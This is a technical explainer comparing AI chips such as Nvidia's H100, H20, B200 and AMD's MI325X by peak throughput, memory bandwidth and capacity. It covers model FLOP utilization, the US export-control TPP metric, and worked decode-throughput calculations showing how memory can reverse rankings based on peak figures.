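# Effective AI compute versus peak FLOPs: comparing, counting and regulating AI chips

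## What a chip's peak figure says and what AI work needs from a chip

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the matrix arithmetic inside neural networks. Most of those in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia; AMD, Google, Huawei and some smaller firms make the rest. Buyers, analysts and governments usually compare these chips by peak throughput, the most arithmetic operations a chip can perform in a second. That number leaves out memory, and Nvidia's H100 and H20 show how much this can matter. The H100, which dates from 2022, performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *Chip Specifications*, a list from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The H20 is a cut-down H100 for the Chinese market, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) puts it at 296 trillion,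 about 15% as much. But the H20 has about 1.2 times as much memory as the H100, at 96 gigabytes (GB) to 80, and reads it about 1.2 times as fast, at 4.0 terabytes per second (TB/s) to 3.35.

Which of the two is worth more depends on who is comparing them. A developer training a new model wants the training run to finish in weeks rather than years. An inference provider, a company that runs finished models for customers, wants each chip to produce as many words per second as possible while still serving each customer at an acceptable speed. A regulator has a harder job because it has to judge what somebody else could do with the chip, preferably before the chip ships and from a number that is hard to dispute, such as peak throughput.

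People who compare hardware sometimes use "effective compute" to mean the work a chip delivers on a real job, as opposed to its peak. Only that meaning is needed for comparing chips. In AI policy and forecasting, the phrase usually means the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same quality with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ operations using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ of effective compute, even though the chips are no faster.

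### Arithmetic, memory and links

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s counts these per second. A teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of them and a petaFLOP/s (PFLOP/s) is a thousand trillion. Multiplying matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running sum, and each of these multiply-and-add steps counts as two operations. Since 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had special circuits for this, called tensor cores. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the first generation of tensor cores did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle.

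A maker can calculate a chip's peak figure without running a program, by multiplying the operations each core can do per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. The chip reaches that figure only if every core is busy in every cycle, and Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that real computing may never reach it. They still use peak figures because these can be compared across products and over almost two decades.

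A peak figure also applies only to a particular number format, and for integer formats the unit is OP/s instead of FLOP/s. AI work mostly uses 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, and 8-bit numbers, which take one. Halving the length makes numbers less precise, but it also halves the memory they need, reduces the circuitry and usually doubles the throughput. The H100, for example, does 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 in 8-bit. US export rules account for this with a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is throughput multiplied by bit length.

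A chip's memory has a capacity, which is how many bytes it holds, and a bandwidth, which is how many bytes per second the processor can read from it or write to it. Most data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor in the same package. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the bandwidth of a single stack rose from 128 GB/s in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026. A few designs, including the language processing units (LPUs) of the start-up Groq, keep everything in SRAM, a much faster memory on the processor die itself, which has room for very little of it.

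Fetching data also takes a lot of energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts one access to off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation, using figures from an older manufacturing process.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so chips also need links to each other. Nvidia lists the H100's interconnect bandwidth as 900 GB/s, counting both directions, while SemiAnalysis lists 450 GB/s. Both figures are well below the bandwidth of the chip's own memory.

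### What training and inference need

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 GB in 16-bit format and 70 GB in 8-bit.

Training runs huge numbers of tokens through the model at once. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, and Patel and Singh estimate 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. At peak 16-bit throughput, a thousand H100s would need about 74 days for that, and a thousand H20s about 16 months. No run gets near the peak. The share of peak throughput that goes into the model's necessary arithmetic is called model FLOP utilization, or MFU. The H20 would probably use a larger share of its smaller peak, but a developer with a choice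 would still readily pick the H100.

Inference has two phases. The first, prefill, resembles training. The chip processes the whole prompt together, using each weight it fetches from memory for every token, so it does many operations per byte fetched. For Llama 3 70B, a 2,000-token prompt takes about 280 trillion operations, at two per weight per token. In 8-bit arithmetic, that takes at least 0.14 seconds on an H100 and 0.95 seconds on an H20.

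The order reverses in the next stage, decode, when the model writes its answer. The model has to write one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. Producing a token requires a pass through all 70 GB of weights, layer by layer. The weights don't fit in the processor's cache, which is only 126 MB even on Nvidia's newer B200, according to Sharma (2025) in *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference*. By the time the chip reaches the last layer, later weights have replaced the first layer's in the cache, so the chip has to read all 70 GB again for the next token.

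The H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to do that reading at 3.35 TB/s, and 0.07 milliseconds to do the token's arithmetic at peak speed. The H20 does the reading in 17.5 milliseconds, so it can write up to 57 tokens per second for a single user, compared with at most 48 for the H100. Its arithmetic takes nearly seven times as long as the H100's, but half a millisecond hardly matters here. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported a slightly larger lead, putting one of Nvidia's China chips more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference. Their headline names the H20.

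A simulation supports this. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a modelling tool for machine-learning systems, simulated a small model, Llama 3 8B, decoding for one user on one GPU, and improved one hardware figure at a time by 10%. More memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while more peak throughput made no difference. The tool can also calculate the hardware needed for a target speed, which is closer to what a buyer needs. To generate a token every 50 milliseconds with a 70-billion-weight model in 16-bit format, a chip must read 140 GB in that time, or 2.8 TB/s. Nvidia's older A100 can read only 2 TB/s.

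Serving one user per chip is an extreme case that few providers could afford. Providers instead group requests into batches. With a batch size of 32, the chip reads the weights once to produce 32 tokens, one for each conversation, so it does 32 times as much arithmetic for the same amount of weight reading. When the batch is large enough, arithmetic becomes the limit again. The batch size at which this happens depends on the chip's ridge point, which is the ratio of its arithmetic throughput to its memory bandwidth.

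The KV cache limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once. It stores attention data ("keys" and "values") for every token of a conversation so far. This saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new token, but the chip has to read the cache at every step, and conversations generally cannot share it. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes up 1.3 GB for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB for one of 128,000. With 70 GB of weights loaded, an H100 has 10 GB left, enough for seven of the shorter conversations, and an H20 has room for nineteen, but neither can fit even one of the longer conversations.

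Memory capacity thus limits how far a provider can share the weights across requests, so a larger memory can also increase speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak throughput as the H100, 1.4 times the bandwidth and nearly twice the capacity. Nvidia advertises it as 1.9 times as fast as the H100 on the older Llama 2 70B, using a batch size of 8 on the H100 and 32 on the H200, according to the small print. The figure is preliminary and comes from a test Nvidia chose, but the direction is what one would expect.

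This depends on the type of model. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion models, which draft all the tokens together and then refine them, increase only the demand for arithmetic. But for today's dominant models, they say that high throughput on a giant die does not necessarily mean high performance in decode.

### The chips side by side

Chipmakers publish most of the figures needed for a comparison, but they report them in different ways. For the H100 and H200, Nvidia lists throughput in a mode that skips zeros in the data, which is twice the ordinary ("dense") rate. For the B200 and its successor, Rubin, it gives totals for boards of eight and marks the Rubin figures as preliminary. AMD lists both rates for its MI325X, and Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* covers the seventh generation of Google's own chip, the TPU. The H20's figures come from the trade press. TweakTown doesn't give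 the number format for its figure of 296 TFLOP/s, but it also reports that the H100 is 6.68 times as fast, which is consistent with dense 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure would then be half as high. The figures for Groq's first LPU come from Sharma's comparison. For the Groq 3 LPU, which Nvidia now sells alongside Rubin, the memory figures come from Nvidia and the throughput comes from StorageReview.

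| Chip | Peak 8-bit (dense TFLOP/s) | Peak 16-bit (dense TFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979 | 989 | 3.35 | 80 | 700 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 1,979 | 989 | 4.8 | 141 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 148 (inferred) | 4.0 | 96 | 400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 180 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 4,000 | 22 | 288 | – |
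| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 1,307 | 6.0 | 256 | 1,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 4,614 | 2,307 | 7.4 | 192 | about 1,000 (inferred) |
| Groq LPU, first generation | – | 188 | 80 | 0.23 | 215 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 1,200 | – | 150 | 0.5 | 600 (unconfirmed) |

The power column is the least reliable. Sharma lists the B200 at 1,000 watts, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists it at 1,200. Google publishes no figure per chip, so xpu.pub divided the nearly 10 megawatts that Google quotes for 9,216 chips to get about a kilowatt each. The 600 watts for the Groq 3 LPU is one analyst's number, which More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (2026) reports but could not confirm. Sources also differ on the B200's memory capacity. Sharma and Tom's Hardware both give 192 GB, while Nvidia's datasheet (2026) for a server with eight B200s works out to 180 GB each. Huawei's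 Ascend 910C belongs in the same comparison, but a datasheet alone is not enough to establish its figures.

### Throughput against bandwidth over time

Peak throughput has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted exponential trends to them. Dense 16-bit throughput doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.41, so the arithmetic available for each byte of bandwidth rose by about a third every year. Ma and Patterson find the same trend in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing uses. On Nvidia's GPUs, 64-bit throughput grew 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth grew 17-fold. Cost gives makers a reason to limit bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that HBM became about 35% more expensive per unit of bandwidth between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory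 had been getting cheaper.

They expect the gap to keep widening, but the latest chips make that less certain. Much of the long-run divergence comes from tensor cores. Together with hardware support for 16-bit numbers, which came a year earlier, they raised 16-bit throughput roughly tenfold, and a maker can introduce each feature only once. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 6.6-fold and 16-bit throughput only 4-fold, so by that measure memory has been catching up since 2022. But 8-bit throughput rose 8.8-fold over the same period, so memory fell further behind on that measure.

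## Putting peak figures on the same footing

Nvidia's B200 is 2.3 times as fast as its H100 when both are measured in the same format and without the sparse mode. Patel and Singh put the widely quoted 4-bit speed of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at 18,000 to 20,000 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing these two figures makes Blackwell look at least nine times as fast, but they are for different formats.

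Half of each headline figure comes from sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros in matrices where two of every four neighbouring weights are zero ("2:4 sparsity"), and the headline figure counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Few models have weights in that pattern, so a comparison should use the dense rate. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks ("experts"), but this is not 2:4 sparsity. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that choosing a few experts doesn't put zeros into those experts' matrices.

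Dense and sparse figures are easy to mix up, even for careful analysts. For the H100, 1,979 TFLOP/s is both the sparse 16-bit rate and the dense 8-bit rate. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, mixes the two in a comparison of eight-GPU servers. It gives dense figures for the H200 and B200 servers but the sparse figure, 5 PFLOP/s, for the A100 server, whose dense rate is about 2.5 PFLOP/s.

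The next correction is for number format. Halving the B200's 18,000 leaves 9,000 TFLOP/s in dense 4-bit arithmetic, which corresponds to 4,500 in 8-bit and 2,250 in 16-bit. The right format is the one the job will use. IFP mostly compares Blackwell with the H200 in 8-bit because leading AI companies were using 8-bit more than 4-bit at the time, even on Blackwell. If the job is unknown, the safest choice is a format that both chips support.

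Both figures also have to cover the same amount of hardware. A B200 package holds two processor dies, a standard board holds eight packages and a GB200 rack holds 72. The peak per GPU is higher in the rack than on the board. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides Nvidia's 180 PFLOP/s for the rack by 72 and gets 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, 11% more than the 2,250 for a GPU on a board.

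Peak throughput is also proportional to clock speed. Each of the H100's 132 cores does 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle, and in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at Nvidia trace the official 989 TFLOP/s to a clock of 1,830 MHz. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) lists a base clock of 1,665 MHz, which would give 900 TFLOP/s, and a boost clock of 1,980 MHz, which would give 1,071. Under load, the chip's power and temperature controls can change the clock by hundreds of megahertz several times a second, according to Pedersen and colleagues. A fair comparison would use the clock each chip can sustain, which usually has to be measured because datasheets rarely give it.

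### Total processing performance

The Federal Register (2023) gives the exact formula for TPP, the measure in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each step as two operations, as datasheets do, so in practice TPP is the datasheet's TFLOP/s times the bit length. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in bit length, TPP uses the longer length. It is based on dense rates at the highest speed the maker claims, added up across all the processing units on the chip, in whichever format gives the highest score.

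| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | – | 2,368 |
| Nvidia H100, H200 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 = 20,912 | 2,615 × 8 = 20,920 | – | 20,920 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 | 54,000 |

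(With its 16-bit throughput rounded to 1,300, the MI325X comes to 20,800.)

Multiplying by bit length counts one 16-bit operation as two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones. For most of these chips the score is the same in every format, because halving the bit length doubles the throughput. The B300 is an exception because its 4-bit arithmetic is 1.5 times as fast as that of its predecessor, the B200, while its 8-bit and 16-bit rates are unchanged. Its TPP is therefore 50% higher, though a developer training in 8-bit gets no extra throughput. Rubin's score also depends on the format, and Nvidia's preliminary figures put it at 140,000 in 8-bit and 64,000 in 16-bit.

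### When 4-bit arithmetic replaces 8-bit

A model needs about the same number of multiplications in any number format, so if it works as well in 4-bit as in 8-bit, each 4-bit operation replaces one 8-bit operation. The shortest format the H200 supports is 8-bit, in which it does 1,979 trillion operations per second. The B300 does 13,500 trillion per second in 4-bit, so it is 6.8 times as fast for such a model. For a model that needs 8-bit arithmetic, the B300 is 2.3 times as fast. The ratio of their TPPs is 3.4, which is too low for the first model and too high for the second.

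At the end of 2025, the second case was much more common in training. IFP reported that no flagship model was known to have been trained in 4-bit and that developers were only starting to adopt 8-bit training. OpenAI had used 4-bit numbers for its GPT-OSS models, but mixed them with longer ones, so the multiplications had to run at the 8-bit rate. Nvidia researchers had trained a 12-billion-weight model in the company's 4-bit format, NVFP4, with little loss of quality.

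In inference, 4-bit arithmetic can speed up prefill. Decode benefits from 4-bit weights mostly because the chip reads half as many bytes as it would with 8-bit weights, and it doesn't need 4-bit arithmetic to do that. IFP notes that an H200 can store weights in 4-bit and convert them to 8-bit for the calculation.

The choice of number format can reverse a ranking. The research group Epoch AI used TPP to estimate chip performance per dollar. By this estimate, the GB300 (the rack version of the B300) was 32% ahead of the GB200 in the last quarter of 2025. That lead comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. IFP lists both at 5,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit, and at that rate the GB300 gives about 12% less performance per dollar.

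Later experiments show that 4-bit training gains less speed than peak figures suggest. *Format-Aware Fusion* measured training speed on 32 GPUs in GB200 systems, whose 4-bit peak is four times their 16-bit peak. Each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second in 16-bit, 27,622 with the NVFP4 code in Nvidia's software library, and 37,877 with the fastest custom code, which used another 4-bit format. The speedup was only about 1.5 to 2 times, most likely because only some of the work moves to 4-bit; the last layer, for example, stayed in 16-bit. *Quartet II* (2026) found a similar speedup, 1.85 times, for a 1.1-billion-weight model on a single consumer GPU. About 60% of the running time went to operations that the 4-bit method does not change. That share should shrink in larger models, so 4-bit peaks may become a better guide to training speed.

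### How fast a chip can multiply matrices

Even a program that only multiplies large matrices falls well short of the peak. Tao and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, ran such a program on eight B300s, keeping them under continuous load for at least eight seconds before each measurement. The best sustained 16-bit rate was 1,422 TFLOP/s, 63% of the rated peak of 2,250.

Power was the main limit on speed in the largest multiplications, where the chips were reaching their cap of about 1.1 kilowatts. In a related test, Tao and colleagues split the work among 16 experts, each with its own weight matrix. As the matrices grew, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and throughput fell from 1,366 to 1,163 TFLOP/s, while the work done per clock cycle hardly changed. They also found that speed depends on the values in the matrices, so a benchmark needs realistic values.

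Small matrices also waste capacity because the software cuts each matrix into tiles of fixed size and pads incomplete tiles with zeros, which the chip then multiplies. Pedersen and colleagues found that on the H100 and GB200, padding added 2 to 3% to the arithmetic on average for large matrices whose sides are multiples of 128. For sides under 512, it could add more than 50%.

Chips differ in how much of their peak throughput they lose on small matrices, so peak figures can misrank them even on pure arithmetic. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found that Intel's Gaudi 2 was faster than the H100 on matrices about a thousand numbers wide, even though its 8-bit peak of 865 TFLOP/s is less than half the H100's.

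### Model FLOP utilization

Training also involves work other than multiplying matrices, such as exchanging data between chips. MFU covers the whole process:

MFU = F / (G × T × C)

F is the number of operations the model needs for one training step, G the number of chips, T the length of the step in seconds and C the peak throughput of one chip. F is usually six operations per weight per token. For mixture-of-experts models, only the weights a token uses count.

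F doesn't count repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, a technique called recomputation. In a test on four B300s, Tao and colleagues found that recomputing everything cut peak memory use by 25% and throughput by 21%. MFU fell even though the chips were just as busy. Too little memory can therefore slow training as well as inference.

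Meta reported an MFU of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. At 40%, training Llama 3 70B on a thousand H100s would take about six months instead of the 74 days at peak speed. MFU on newer chips is in a similar range. The table includes figures from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software and tests it on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model. All percentages are relative to the dense 16-bit peak, whatever format the run used.

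| Training run | Chip | Delivered TFLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | H100 | about 380–430 | 38–43% |
| *Megatron Core*, DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | H100 | 368 | 37% |
| *Megatron Core*, DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 1,048 | 42% |
| *Megatron Core*, DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 1,233 | 49% |
| Tao and colleagues, 13 to 296 billion weights, 16-bit | B300 | 768–903 | 34–40% |
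| Tao and colleagues, 1.2 trillion weights, mainly 8-bit | B300 | 858 | 38% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion*, 16-bit | GB200 | about 1,090 | 44% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion*, 4-bit | GB200 | about 1,600–2,190 | 64–88% |

An MFU is of little use without the peak used to calculate it. The 88% in the last row falls to 22% when measured against the GB200's 4-bit peak of 10,000 TFLOP/s, so it doesn't mean the chip was almost fully used. The 8-bit run on H100s similarly drops from 37% to 19%.

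Published figures also tend to come from favorable conditions. Tao and colleagues ran one configuration three times and got 855, 781 and 740 TFLOP/s, and their main table lists the 855. They also assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. When they used a 41-billion-weight model's own routing instead, throughput was 9% lower. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, gives an MFU of 21% for steady training and also the 18% that includes slow periods after restarts, which is the figure that determines how long a run takes.

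At Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues found an average utilization of about 20% over two weeks on a group of large internal clusters, though they consider 35 to 50% healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported an MFU, and some of those figures were wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54%, but its software had miscounted the operations the model needed, and counters on the chips measured 26%. These counters record how often the tensor cores are busy and how fast the clock runs, so they work without information about the model.

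### What a normalised peak predicts

The ratio of two chips' delivered throughput is the ratio of their peaks times the ratio of their MFUs. Comparing peaks therefore works when the MFUs are similar, as they tend to be in large, well-tuned training runs on mature software. The GB200's 8-bit peak is 2.5 times the H100's, and it delivered 2.8 times the H100's throughput in the DeepSeek-V3 runs. If both MFUs are between 35 and 50%, the throughput ratio predicted from peaks is off by a factor of 1.4 at most. That is accurate enough to rank an H20 below an H100 for training, but not to choose between an MI325X and an H200, whose peaks differ by a factor of 1.3. The GB300 has the same 8-bit peak as the GB200 but delivered 18% more throughput, probably in part because it has more memory.

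The prediction is less accurate for small models and new hardware. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports that a B200 trained a 1.3-billion-weight language model 1.55 times as fast as an H200, although its peak is 2.3 times as high. Using some of the B200's new features requires rewriting low-level code. Chips with less mature software, such as Huawei's, need their own MFU estimate. Even a perfectly normalised peak can rank chips in the wrong order for decode, where the H20 can beat the H100.

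## Finding which resource limits a workload

Whether an H20 really beats an H100 in decode depends on the model, the number of users and the number of chips working together. Three checks on datasheet figures give a first answer. The weights have to fit in the chips' memory. The memory left over, divided by the KV cache of one conversation, then gives the largest possible batch. The last check is whether a decode step, which adds one token to every conversation in the batch, takes longer in arithmetic or in memory reading:

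step time = max(2 × parameters × batch size ÷ peak throughput, (weights + KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth)

"Parameters" is the number of weights, "weights" and "KV cache" are sizes in bytes, and the cache covers the whole batch. The formula takes the longer of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can fetch the next data while it processes the current data. Dividing the batch size by the step time gives tokens per second. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the same formula but leaves out the KV cache for short conversations. Engineers call a workload compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if reading from memory does.

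### The ridge point and throughput per gigabyte

A workload's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it does per byte it reads. A chip's ridge point is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth, and a workload with an intensity below that is memory-bound. For 8-bit arithmetic, the ridge point is 591 operations per byte on the H100 and 74 on the H20. In decode, each 8-bit weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per conversation in the batch. When conversations are short, arithmetic therefore becomes the limit at a batch size of about 295 on the H100 and 37 on the H20.

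Switching both weights and arithmetic to 16-bit leaves these batch sizes unchanged, because the chip then does half as many operations per second and has twice as many bytes to read. Storing the weights in a shorter format than the arithmetic uses reduces the batch size needed. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 needs a batch of only 148.

The ridge point leaves out memory capacity, so *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) pairs it with throughput per gigabyte of memory. This ratio shows how much arithmetic throughput a buyer must buy to get the memory a model needs. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. Holding them takes at least nine H100s, which together provide about 17,800 TFLOP/s, even if they serve only one user. Eight H20s can hold them with almost 100 GB to spare and provide about 2,400 TFLOP/s.

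| Chip | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Throughput per gigabyte (TFLOP/s per GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 74 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia H100 | 591 | 24.7 |
| Nvidia H200 | 412 | 14.0 |
| Nvidia B200 | 563 | 25.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 795 | 60.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 436 | 10.2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 624 | 24.0 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 8 | 2,400 |

Both columns use dense 8-bit throughput. Yuan and Long use 16-bit throughput for the second ratio, which halves most of the figures.

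The paper argues for the HTX-301, a product from the Taiwanese firm Skymizer with cheap, slow memory and little arithmetic capacity. Its acknowledgments thank Skymizer's chief executive. This doesn't affect the two ratios, which are simple divisions of published figures, but the paper's choice of benchmarks calls for more caution.

*FengHuang* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also uses throughput per gigabyte to argue for a new design, this one from Microsoft Research. It reports that the ratio rose about 34-fold from Nvidia's V100 to the GB200. In dense 16-bit arithmetic, the rise from the V100 to the B200 is only about threefold, so most of the 34-fold increase probably comes from counting shorter number formats. But from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models' arithmetic per token fell about tenfold relative to the memory they take up.

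### One model on one, two and eight chips

Suppose a provider serves Llama 3 70B in 8-bit, with 4,096 tokens in each conversation. If the KV cache is also in 8-bit, it takes up 0.67 GB per conversation, half as much as in 16-bit. The table shows the formula's results when conversations fill the memory left after the weights are loaded. Chips that work together split one copy of the weights.

| Chips | Conversations | Arithmetic per step (ms) | Reading per step (ms) | Tokens per second |
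|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | 14 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 590 |
| 1 H20 | 38 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 1,590 |
| 2 H100s | 134 | 4.7 | 23.9 | 5,600 |
| 2 H20s | 181 | 42.8 | 23.9 | 4,200 |
| 8 H100s | 849 | 7.5 | 23.9 | 35,600 |
| 8 H20s | 1,040 | 61.5 | 24.0 | 16,900 |

On a single chip, the H20 is 2.7 times as fast as the H100, mostly because its larger memory has room for many more conversations alongside the model's weights. Its bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high, which explains little of the speedup.

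The reading times are nearly the same because both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their entire memory. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes on inference, gives a figure of about 20 milliseconds across many generations of HBM. A decode step never needs to read more than the whole memory, so if it takes much longer than this full read time, something other than bandwidth must be slowing it down.

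Two H100s pooled together already produce more than two pooled H20s. Pooling saves memory because each pair stores the weights once instead of twice, and this helps the H100 more because a single H100 has so little memory to spare. Going from one chip to eight raises the H100's output per chip from 590 to about 4,400 tokens per second. The H20's output per chip rises only from 1,590 to 2,110, where its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Eight H20s run separately, each with its own copy of the model, would still produce more than eight H100s run the same way.

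Throughput also depends on how many conversations run at once. Eight pooled H20s reach their maximum of 16,900 tokens per second at about 58 conversations, and adding more only makes everyone wait longer. Below about 77 conversations, the eight H20s are faster than eight H100s because they have higher bandwidth. With 32 conversations, for example, the H20s produce 11,200 tokens per second and the H100s produce 9,400.

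Longer conversations also favor the H20. At 16,384 tokens per conversation, the eight H20s are memory-bound again and reach 10,800 tokens per second, compared with 8,900 for the H100s. The H20s overtake the H100s at about 8,600 tokens. Conversation length also determines whether the H100 can become compute-bound, because each extra conversation adds both arithmetic and a cache for the chip to read. At 4,096 tokens, each one adds only 209 operations per byte, so no batch size can bring the H100 to its ridge point of 591. The H100 can reach that point only with conversations shorter than about 1,450 tokens.

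Either chip can rank higher, even when both run the same model in the same number format. Ranking them by peak throughput is correct for a provider with many users, pooled chips and fairly short conversations, but wrong in the other cases here.

### What the formula leaves out

These speeds are upper limits. The formula leaves out the arithmetic in attention, the communication between chips and all software overhead, and it assumes that weights and conversations can fill the whole memory. The last assumption matters most for the single H100. If the software needed 5 GB for intermediate results, the H100 would have room for 7 conversations instead of 14, and the H20 for 31 instead of 38.

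Counting attention adds about 8% to the arithmetic at 4,096 tokens, which lowers the eight H20s' maximum to about 15,700 tokens per second and leaves the H100s' unchanged. Reading and arithmetic may also not overlap fully. *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* uses a stricter formula, in which the chip reads the KV cache separately and can overlap arithmetic only with reading the weights. For eight chips, this gives about 29,500 tokens per second for the H100s and 12,500 for the H20s. The results for one chip barely change, and the rankings stay the same in both cases.

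Communication delays matter when steps are short. Chips that share a model must combine their partial results several times in every layer. By Erdil's approximation, this would take eight chips running Llama 3 70B about 1.2 milliseconds per token. That is a small part of a 24-millisecond step, but with 32 conversations a step on the H100s takes only 3.4 milliseconds. The delay grows with the number of chips, so adding chips eventually slows each user's answer. By Erdil's formula, this happens beyond about 16 H100s for this model in 8-bit. Erdil compared a version of the performance model that includes these delays with real services running Llama 3 8B and 70B, and found that the fastest were within a factor of two of the predicted maximum speed.

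The formula is least reliable for a single user on a fast chip. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decode at batch size 1 on four Nvidia GPUs. The L4, whose memory delivers only 300 GB/s, typically reached 69% of the speed predicted from its bandwidth, while the H100 reached 26%. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a rival chip, found that the H100 used 32% of its bandwidth when several chips shared a model. The H100 reached full bandwidth only when processing more than about 1 GB of data at a time, and most matrices in a language model are much smaller. Starting each small operation also takes time. The H20's 1.2-fold advantage in bandwidth could therefore shrink or disappear for a single user, though its advantage in capacity is less likely to.

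### Is inference memory-bound?

Most prefill is not memory-bound, and whether decode is depends on how the provider runs the model. NVIDIA advises customers who want the most tokens per second to push their workloads into the compute-bound region, and describes decode as memory-bound when a fast response matters more. Many papers on inference hardware nevertheless start from the claim that inference is memory-bound. For example, Tomar, Hooper and colleagues (2025) write in *XQUANT* that language-model inference has low arithmetic intensity for most batch sizes and context lengths. They propose storing a compressed copy of each layer's inputs instead of the KV cache and recalculating the keys and values from it at every step, since the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

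Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to become compute-bound. The arithmetic term in the formula counts only the weights a token uses, but the reading term counts every weight that any token in the batch uses. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, including 8 of the 256 experts in each layer. Another user's token will mostly go to different experts, so the chip has to read those as well. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) warns that a large batch may need nearly all 671 billion weights.

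*Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) gives a formula for the number of experts a batch uses, assuming that tokens spread evenly:

experts read = n × (1 − (1 − k/n)^B)

Here n is the number of experts in a layer, k is the number each token uses, and B is the batch size in tokens. For DeepSeek-R1, a batch of 32 tokens uses about 163 experts per layer, each processing fewer than two tokens on average. A batch of 128 uses about 252 experts, each processing about four tokens on average. A dense model would use every weight for all 128 tokens.

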